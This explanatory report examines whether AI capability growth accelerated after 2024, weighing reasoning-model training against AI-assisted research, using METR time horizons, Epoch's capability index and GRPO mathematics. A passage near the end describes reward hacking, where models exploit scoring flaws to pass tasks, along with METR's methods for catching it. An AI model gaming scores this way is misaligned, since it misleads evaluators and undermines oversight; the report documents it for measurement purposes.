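# Reasoning models as a rival explanation for faster AI progress since 2024

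## What are reasoning models, and what are the two explanations for faster progress?

A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought, its intermediate working, before it answers. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. By the end of February 2025, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released their own.

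Since 2024, several measures of AI capability have risen faster than before. One explanation is the new training method. Another is that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research by writing code and running experiments for the people who build the next model. The two explanations lead to quite different expectations about the coming years.

### Language models before and after o1

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Up to 2024, developers made language models in two stages. In pretraining, which used nearly all the computation, they ran the network over an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusted its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting model could continue any document but was awkward to use. They then tuned it lightly, on answers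 that people had written and on people's judgements of which of two answers was better, until it behaved like an assistant. Progress came mostly from repeating pretraining with more computation, more data and better methods.

Models of this older kind could already reason in writing to some extent. If a user added "let's think step by step" to a question, the model wrote out intermediate steps and got more answers right. Training on people's worked solutions helped further. But DeepSeek-AI (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek-R1* that people have to write these solutions, and that a model that copies them has little chance of finding better ones.

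With o1, OpenAI changed how it trained a model after pretraining. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company applied reinforcement learning on a large scale to the model's chain of thought. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. On the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

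Two graphs in the announcement probably mattered more than the score. One showed accuracy climbing steadily as OpenAI used more computation for reinforcement learning. The other showed it climbing as the finished model spent longer on each problem. Computation used to work on a task, rather than to train the model, is called inference compute. So a lab could now make models more capable by adding computation in two places besides pretraining. But the gains were uneven. In blind comparisons, people did not prefer the preview version of o1 on some natural-language tasks. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted within days that OpenAI had disclosed little about how the training worked.

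DeepSeek published much more in January 2025. Its researchers took a pretrained model and, without using human-written solutions, trained it only on problems whose results a program can check, such as mathematics with a definite final answer or code that must pass a set of tests. This is usually called reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The model tried each problem sixteen times, and training favoured the attempts that passed. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. This is a cleaner comparison than GPT-4o against o1, because the pretrained model was the same throughout.

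The answers also grew longer without anyone asking for length, as the model began to check its work and try other approaches. Accuracy and length both jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from better training and how much from longer thinking. This first version, R1-Zero, wrote answers that were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it did poorly at general writing. DeepSeek needed further rounds of training to produce the R1 that it released.

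### The time horizon

Most of the evidence about the pace of progress comes from two measures. One is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

They began with people. Skilled professionals attempted most of a set of 170 tasks, mainly in software, and the researchers recorded more than 800 attempts, 2,529 hours in all. The shortest tasks take seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?). Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and rewriting a trading simulator to run about thirty times faster takes 8 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who finished it. AI agents,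 meaning models with software that lets them run commands and see the results, then tried each task about eight times. For each agent the researchers fitted a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the agent's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half. With base-2 logarithms and $\beta$ set to 0.6, an agent with a two-hour horizon has a 65% chance of success on a one-hour task, 35% on a four-hour task, and 80% on a task of about 24 minutes. Its 80% horizon is therefore about five times shorter than its 50% horizon, which is within the range of four to six times that Kwa and colleagues found.

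The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Over that period the best horizon doubled every 207 days, or roughly seven months, an interval called the doubling time.

People often misread the number. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long the agent works unattended. Agents usually finish much faster than a person would. An agent's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of tasks of about that length, always failed on a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are also based on people who are new to the code. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer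 than the software's maintainers.

The time-horizon scale has weaknesses that affect any claim about acceleration. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Horizons rose from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Most of that increase falls in the range where difficulty hardly rises, so some of the apparent speed may come from the scale itself.

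The longest time horizons are hard to measure because data are scarce. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, but had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The doubling time is more robust than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human timings could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation.

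### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and most benchmarks wear out within one to three years because models come close to full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, joins many of them into one scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fits this formula to all the scores it has:

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

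$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, which is its ECI. $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, which reflects how much its problems vary in difficulty. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but difficulty is estimated from the AI scores, not from human timings.

On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130, and GPT-5 (August 2025) 150. GPT-4 solved 92% of a set of grade-school word problems but 1% of a mock AIME. GPT-5 solved about 90% of the mock AIME and about a quarter of FrontierMath, a much harder collection. The scale has no natural unit, but on any one benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Anthropic has an internal version of the scale, called the AECI.

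### Two causal chains

A lab can improve a model by training it with more computation, or by finding algorithms and data that get more out of the same computation. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently it is used. If a lab uses four times the computation and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute rises twelvefold.

According to the reasoning-model explanation, developers reward a model in training for passing checkable tasks, and the model learns to work through a problem at length, catching errors and trying other routes. Longer thinking now improves results, so developers let the model use more inference compute. The model then fails partway through fewer long tasks, so its time horizon and ECI rise. None of this requires researchers to work faster than they did in 2023. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026)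 acknowledges that this explanation combines several causes: heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning, which all arrived within the same few months.

That easily accounts for a jump, but it needs another premise to account for years of faster growth. Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, supplied the premise that labs have been scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points. Suppose a lab spends 1% as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. It can raise that tenfold for little money, and then tenfold again, at which point it spends the same amount on both. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can't keep growing much faster than the whole budget.

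The AI-assistance explanation is that models write and debug code and help run experiments, so each researcher gets more done. Uplift is the factor by which each researcher's output rises. The lab then finds more improvements per month, so its effective compute grows faster and each year's models score higher than they otherwise would have. This process would work with any training method.

Faster coding can speed up research by less than it speeds up the coding itself. A researcher might spend half the day on code and half on other work, such as choosing what to try and making sense of results, and need both in fixed proportion. If coding became three times faster, output would rise by half. Even if coding took no time, output would only double. This limit came up in the discussion of an essay by Thomas Kwa on uplift at Anthropic. Testing more ideas also requires more chips.

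### A jump or a steeper slope

A level shift is a one-off jump in capability, after which growth carries on at its old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the yearly rate. Epoch AI has fitted one line to the record-setting non-reasoning models and another to the record-setting reasoning models, and the two make a convenient example. In September 2024 the first stood at about 132.6 points and was rising by 6 a year. The second started at 137.3 and has risen by 14 a year. Carried forward, with the jump and the slope also taken separately, they give:

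| ECI of the best model | Sept 2024 | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old line continues | 132.6 | 138.6 | 144.6 |
| Level shift only | 137.3 | 143.3 | 149.3 |
| Slope change only | 132.6 | 146.6 | 160.6 |
| Both | 137.3 | 151.3 | 165.3 |

After two years the bottom row is almost 21 points above the top one, and the jump supplies fewer than 5 of them. (The top row is a projection. Epoch counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so nothing tests the old line beyond that date.)

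A new method that labs adopted once and never scaled up would produce the pattern in the second row. AI assistance would steepen the line, slightly at first and then more, if better models kept raising uplift. But a series of jumps, one for each large increase in reinforcement learning, looks just like a steeper slope until the jumps stop.

### What hangs on the answer

If the speed-up came from scaling a new method off a low base, it may fade once the cheap increases are gone, and growth would fall back towards the pace that budgets and human ideas can sustain. If it came from AI assistance, it could compound, because better models speed up the research that produces even better models, but only if uplift grew faster than new improvements became harder to find. The strong form of this loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards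 Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away.

There are also two speed-ups to explain. The first dates from 2024, when the best ECI score began rising nearly twice as fast, by Epoch AI's estimate. The second may have begun in late 2025, and the main evidence for it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. The shape of the second speed-up is also debatable, since Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model and no change in the rate of progress.

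Reasoning training could explain the faster progress in 2024 and AI assistance the faster progress in 2026, or both could contribute at the same time. The two also reinforce each other. Reasoning training makes models better at programming and so more useful to researchers, who can use that help to build more checkable tasks for training the next model. Separating their effects requires estimating how fast scores would have risen with the new training but without the AI help.

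## Did AI progress speed up in 2024, and by how much?

AI progress probably sped up in 2024, by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index both rose faster after 2024 than before. But the factor could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and the change could have come at almost any point between early 2023 and late 2024, or gradually. The estimates are based on one or two dozen record-setting models, so small choices about which models and tasks to include change the results a lot.

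### How fast the time horizon has doubled

Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. Their estimate was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. They already suspected that progress had sped up. OpenAI's o3 was so far above the line that, if the old trend had held, a gap that large would occur by chance about 6 times in 1,000. Fitting only the 2024 models gave a doubling time of 143 days, but the researchers had little confidence in that estimate because only seven leading models came out in 2024 and early 2025.

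They also tested models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes from open-source projects, and got a doubling time of around 70 days. That figure is probably too short. Annotators guessed how long each fix would take a human, and they guessed too low for the easiest fixes, which makes older models look weaker than they were.

In January 2026 METR repeated the analysis with Time Horizon 1.1, its enlarged task suite. It did not retest the models from before 2023, so to cover the whole period it combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones. A doubling time of $d$ days means horizons grow by a factor of $2^{365/d}$ a year.

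| Models in the fit | Doubling time, first suite (days) | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 (days) | Yearly growth, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onwards | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17 times |

Comparing 3.6 with 6.9 understates the contrast, because 3.6 is an average over the whole record, and the fast recent years raise it above the rate before 2023. A fairer comparison splits the record at GPT-4o, released in May 2024, where the change seems to fall. The horizon grew from about 2.4 seconds for the largest version of GPT-2, in November 2019, to about five and a half minutes for GPT-4o. It doubled 7.1 times in those 1,651 days, or once every 232 days. From GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it doubled 5.9 times in 560 days, or once every 96 days.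 Yearly growth rose from threefold to fourteenfold.

This is crude, and splitting the data at GPT-4o makes the speed-up look larger. On METR's new suite, the first GPT-4, from March 2023, has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the version from November 2023 has one of 3.6. Horizons hardly changed for a year after GPT-4, so any trend line that begins at the end of that lull starts from a low point. The 88.6-day figure has this problem too. If the data are split at the first GPT-4 instead, the doubling time is 190 days before and 151 days after, a much smaller change. Most of the disagreement about the size of the speed-up on this measure is about whether to count the lull in the earlier or the later period.

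The horizons themselves look like this:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5–6 min | 3–12 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 1 h | 32 min – 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min – 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min – 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min – 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3–66 h |
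| Claude Mythos Preview | tested Mar 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5–55 h |

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the one for Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. GPT-5's figure here is higher than the 2 hours 17 minutes METR first gave it because the task suite changed. On the first suite, OpenAI's o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes in September 2024, and the full o1 had one of 39 minutes in December.

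The intervals are wide enough that those of neighbouring models overlap, and METR wants readers to take them literally. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gives Opus 4.5's interval on the first task suite as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The trend is steadier than the estimates for individual models, because if a suite's tasks happen to be easy for their length, every model's horizon is overestimated together and the slope hardly changes.

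### The break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace without deciding in advance when it happened. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it kept those that set a new record on the index, which left 17 points. It then fitted two straight segments that meet at a date $\tau$:

$$\text{ECI}(t) = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\; t - \tau)$$

The index rises by $b$ points a year before $\tau$ and by $b + c$ afterwards. Epoch tried 5,000 dates for $\tau$ and kept the one with the smallest total squared error, 8 April 2024. The rate rose at that date from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a factor of 1.85. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, five months later.

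A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more numbers to adjust, here the size of the bend and its date. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) penalises each extra number, and a lower score is better. The bent line scored 43.6 and the straight one 48.8, which gives an evidence ratio of $e^{(48.8-43.6)/2}$, or about 13 to 1 in favour of the bend. A stricter criterion, BIC, reduced this to about 6 to 1.

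Epoch also redrew the 17 points at random 2,000 times, leaving out some models and repeating others. The bent line scored better on AIC in 90% of the redrawn sets and on BIC in about 80%. A similar exercise gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up factor and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. So the data support a speed-up much better than they support April 2024 as its date. On METR's first suite, the same method gave a smaller speed-up of 40% in October 2024.

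Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, ran a similar search over 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They also found a break in April 2024, with a factor of 1.95. Usefully, they worked out how their capability score $C$ (the index before rescaling) relates to METR's time horizon $h$ in models that have both:

$$h = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

$C$ rose by 0.352 a year before the break and by 0.689 a year after it. This formula converts those rates to horizon doubling times of 195 and 100 days. The two measures therefore describe a change of about the same size, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation because the conversion comes from METR's horizons.

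### Eight curves

A line with one bend is only one way for progress to speed up. Growth could also steepen smoothly the whole time, with nothing special about 2024. Epoch AI compared eight shapes in April 2026:

| Curve | Form | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a + bt$ | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a new slope |
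| Piecewise line | At most one bend | A new slope, no jump |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c \ln t)$ | Very gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Pace rises steadily |
| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$ | Pace rises, how fast depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Pace grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Infinite capability at date $t_0$ |

It fitted each of them to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and a measure from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch built the mathematics index from results on individual questions so that easy and hard tests share one scale.

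Epoch compared the curves by how well they predicted later scores. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors on later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and measured the errors again, repeating this through the end of the data. This method, called expanding-window cross-validation, guards against curves that fit past data closely but forecast badly, the usual problem when flexible curves are fitted to few points. Epoch had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

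On three of the four measures, the two separate lines predicted best, with a jump for reasoning models and then a slope two to three times as steep. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. The ECI scores suggest why two lines did better elsewhere. The best score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 142.7 in December (o1), a gain of almost 13 points in six months. It then rose fairly evenly, by about 13 points a year, to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A continuous line with one bend can't reproduce the jump, and a smooth curve steep enough to follow it would tend to overshoot afterwards.

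The split also has an advantage over its rivals because it is the only curve that is told which models are reasoning models. Epoch divided the models this way after their performance was known. No reasoning model existed in June 2024, so the earliest rounds of the test couldn't evaluate a separate line for them. The split's win is decent evidence that something changed with the new models, but it doesn't mean the change was forecast.

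Epoch could not rule out the other accelerating curves. It dropped one observation, or one block of days, at a time and checked whether the ranking of the curves changed. It kept as a possibility any curve that ranked above the leading one in at least 5% of these trials, and several curves met that threshold on each individual measure.

A sudden bend in the trend is hard to distinguish from steady acceleration. If a line bends from 8.3 points a year to 15.5 in the middle of a four-year record, the best-fitting parabola stays within 0.9 points of it throughout. Epoch's 90% intervals for single models are several points wide, so nobody could tell the two apart by eye, and a formal test on 17 data points won't do much better. The distinction matters because a bend would be a reason to look for an event in 2024, whereas a parabola would mean the pace was already rising in 2022 and is still rising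 now.

Progress can also seem to speed up if labs start to publish small upgrades every few weeks, because a chart of record-setting releases then has more points. Epoch therefore prepared the data in four ways, including one that counted only the main numbered models and one that drew a continuous line between records. The broad conclusions held in all four.

In September 2026 Epoch AI updated the two lines and estimated gains of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The previous section's projections use these rates. Their ratio is a little over two, larger than the 1.85 from the bent line, partly because the analyses start at different dates. The earlier analysis went back to December 2021, while the slower line here begins with GPT-4 in March 2023 and runs through ten record-setting models.

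GPT-4 scored about three points above that line, and almost nothing beat it for a year. Claude 3 Opus, in February 2024, was ahead by 0.3 points. The highest score among non-reasoning models then rose from 126.5 to 137.6 in the twelve months to February 2025. So 6 points a year is the average of a year with almost no progress and a year with 11 points. Either non-reasoning models sped up too, or GPT-4 was so far above the trend that the following year looks slow by comparison. The same lull appears in METR's time horizons and caused the same difficulty there.

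### Few models and many false alarms

The most serious statistical doubt comes from Ho and colleagues' own checks. They generated benchmark scores for imaginary models whose progress kept a constant pace, then ran their procedure for detecting changes in pace on those scores. It falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on how noisy the scores were and how long a period they covered.

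Even if the procedure catches every real acceleration, its 38% false alarm rate means that a reported one should multiply the odds by only 1/0.38, or 2.6. That would take someone from 50% confidence to about 72%. The actual data fell just short of triggering an alarm, because the researchers had set the threshold at a doubling of the pace and found a 1.95-fold increase. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which people should then check by other means. They also note that a straight line through the models up to September 2024 would have underestimated the following year only slightly.

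Given the false-alarm rate, the real odds are probably lower than Epoch's 13 to 1. AIC treats the date of the bend as one ordinary parameter, but searching through 5,000 dates creates many chances to fit a bend to noise. Epoch's September update is evidence that the bend is real, because the reasoning line now has 13 record-setting models over 21 months and still climbs at about 14 points a year. A bend that was only noise should have faded as more models were added.

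METR's time horizons provide a second body of evidence, using different tasks and a different scale. However, they cover many of the same models, and only 11 of the 14 models in Time Horizon 1.1 were the best available when they were released. Neither measure alone would convince a sceptic, but together, and with two more years of fast growth, they make it hard to argue that the pace of progress has been constant.

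### Tasks, ceilings and cheating

When METR enlarged its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time from 2023 onwards fell by a fifth, from 165 days to 131, even though the models were the same. The new suite lowered the estimated time horizons of the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the new suite better, but it had no fixed rule for choosing tasks, and another reasonable choice could have lengthened the doubling time instead.

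The ECI has a similar weakness. Splitting one of its benchmarks into two equal halves would double that benchmark's weight without changing any score. Ho and colleagues suspect the collection of benchmarks leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch's three accelerating measures also lean towards programming and mathematics, so the factor of two may not hold for other kinds of work.

Some of the apparent speed-up could also come from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found on METR's scale between 2 and 30 minutes. One can leave it out and compare the two sides. Below it, horizons went from GPT-2's 2.4 seconds to about 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 in March 2022, a doubling every 220 days. Above it, they went from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5, a doubling every 113 days. That is again a factor of about two, so the flat stretch can't be the whole explanation.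 (GPT-2's horizon is very uncertain, and this comparison can't date the change, since it skips the three years in which it happened.)

The suite is running out of hard tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, the horizon estimate depends heavily on modelling assumptions, which METR (2026) examined in a note. Shortly before the note, correcting one mistake in the fit had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

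Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve and lengthens the model's time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a pass, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change only improved the model's results. Excluding publicly available tasks cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of research-engineering problems.

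The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. In noisy data the most extreme values tend to be exaggerated, so the tasks labeled longest are probably shorter than their labels. One attempt to correct for this lowered the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

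These errors affect the growth rate less than the horizon itself, because the rate depends on the horizon's logarithm. If Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, horizons doubled every 90 days from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6. The doubling time is 101 days if its horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes, and 111 days if the 12-hour estimate is cut by 60%. All three are less than half the doubling time before GPT-4o, which was 232 days. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that capabilities were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

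A bias that grew with task length would be worse. ErnestScribbler points out a possible one, which outsiders can't test for without more of METR's data. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the published figures show.

Cheating, by contrast, would inflate scores. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. When METR made Time Horizon 1.1, it fixed or removed tasks that were prone to this. For each new model, METR now runs about 1,000 attempts and flags suspicious ones using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged attempts and correct the scores. Training on the test tasks could also inflate scores, since about 15% of them are public. After Opus 4.6 did very well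 on some of the public tasks, METR asked Anthropic about this, and Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

Reviewers surely miss some cheating. But if time horizons had kept doubling every 232 days after GPT-4o, Opus 4.5 would have reached about 29 minutes, and METR measured 5 hours 20 minutes. For undetected cheating alone to explain that elevenfold gap, most of the model's successes on tasks longer than an hour would have to be fake.

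## How does reinforcement learning on checkable tasks let a model finish longer work?

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks makes a model fail less often per unit of work, partly because the model learns to notice its mistakes and recover from them. Halving the failure rate roughly doubles the length of task the model can finish with a 50% success rate. Researchers disagree about whether the training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable, and the answer affects how long the gains can last.

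### One training step

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In each step the model received 32 problems and wrote 16 attempts at each, and a program rewarded the attempts that passed. (Attempts also earned a reward for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer, which the example below ignores.) DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to score the attempts, because a model in a long training run tends to find ways to get high scores from such a network without solving the problem.

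Each attempt then gets a score, called its advantage, which depends on how it did compared with the rest of its group. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this formula for attempt $i$ out of $G$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model makes four attempts and one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct attempt more probable and the text of the others less so.

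| Correct attempts out of 4 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

The model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves. Correct attempts count most when they are rare, and a single one out of sixteen scores +3.87. So a lab needs problems that are hard but not impossible for its current model, and harder ones as the model improves.

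The method also limits how far one group of attempts can move the model. Training adjusts the network to increase the average of this quantity over all attempts:

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the adjusted model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Making a good attempt more probable raises the total only until $\rho_i$ reaches $1+\varepsilon$, and making a bad one less probable raises it only until $\rho_i$ falls to $1-\varepsilon$. The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

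Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage instead of being marked individually, so a correct answer also reinforces any blunders made along the way. Over millions of attempts, that mostly averages out. If attempts in which the model rechecks its algebra pass more often than those in which it doesn't, rechecking becomes more common. In one example from *DeepSeek-R1*, a half-trained version broke off in the middle of an equation with nested square roots, wrote "wait" several times and went back over its steps. The model's use of "wait" rose suddenly during training.

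A word like "wait" probably does little by itself. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted such words into a pretrained model's answers according to fixed rules. This didn't help as much as borrowing a trained model's own choices, so where a model stops to reconsider and what it does next seem to matter.

### More computation, in training and in use

R1-Zero's final score on the AIME was 77.9% with one answer per problem, and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each problem. The reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computation used for pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

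The two graphs in OpenAI's o1 announcement, one for training compute and one for inference compute, both had logarithmic horizontal axes. A steady climb on such an axis means that each further gain takes a multiple of the computation, so the tenth point costs far more than the first. OpenAI also published AIME scores for a single answer and for a majority vote over 64 answers:

| Model | One answer | Vote over 64 answers |
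|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

The announcement's text gives GPT-4o's score as 12%, the figure quoted earlier. Voting over 64 answers instead of giving one raised GPT-4o's score by four points, while o1-preview, with the new training, scored 35 points higher than GPT-4o when each gave a single answer. Voting is a weak test of the older model, because it helps little when the right answer is rarely the most common one. But the comparison does suggest that nobody could have matched o1's results in 2024 just by sampling more from GPT-4o. o1 reached 93% when a learned scorer chose among 1,000 answers.

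Inference compute can bring very large gains when something can check the answers. OpenAI trained o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With the usual 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, around the middle of the human contestants. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

OpenAI's graphs don't show where the climb ends. Khatri and colleagues studied that question in more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They held out 1,000 mathematics problems from training and found that the share of these the model solved, $R$, followed an S-shaped curve in the amount of training compute $C$:

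$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

The model starts at $R_0$ and approaches a ceiling $A$. It has made half of the possible gain when $C$ equals $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how quickly it climbs. If $B$ is 1, the model has made 80% of the gain at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$, 90% at nine times and 95% at nineteen times. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and correctly forecast the next 50,000.

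The ceiling depends on the method. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, $A$ rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. Many other popular refinements, such as changing the order in which the model sees the problems, mostly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. The formula describes one model trained on one set of problems, so a lab that reaches a ceiling can change the method, the model or the problems and start a new curve. The formula doesn't cover how long labs can afford to keep doing this.

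The middle of an S-shaped curve looks nearly straight when the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so o1's graphs are consistent with a later ceiling. The forecasts may also be less reliable outside a tidy set of mathematics problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both S-shaped curves and straight lines to early training results, and found that the accuracy of the resulting predictions varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

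### Why recovering from errors matters most on long tasks

Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this as the simplest explanation of METR's data. If the failure rate is $\lambda$, the probability of success on a task of length $t$ is

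$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/H}, \qquad H = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

$H$ is the agent's half-life, which is also its 50% time horizon. Halving the failure rate $\lambda$ doubles $H$, because $\lambda$ is in the denominator. An agent with a half-life of one working day finishes half of all one-day tasks but only a quarter of two-day tasks, since it has to get through both days. Ord suggests that success falls this way because a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task.

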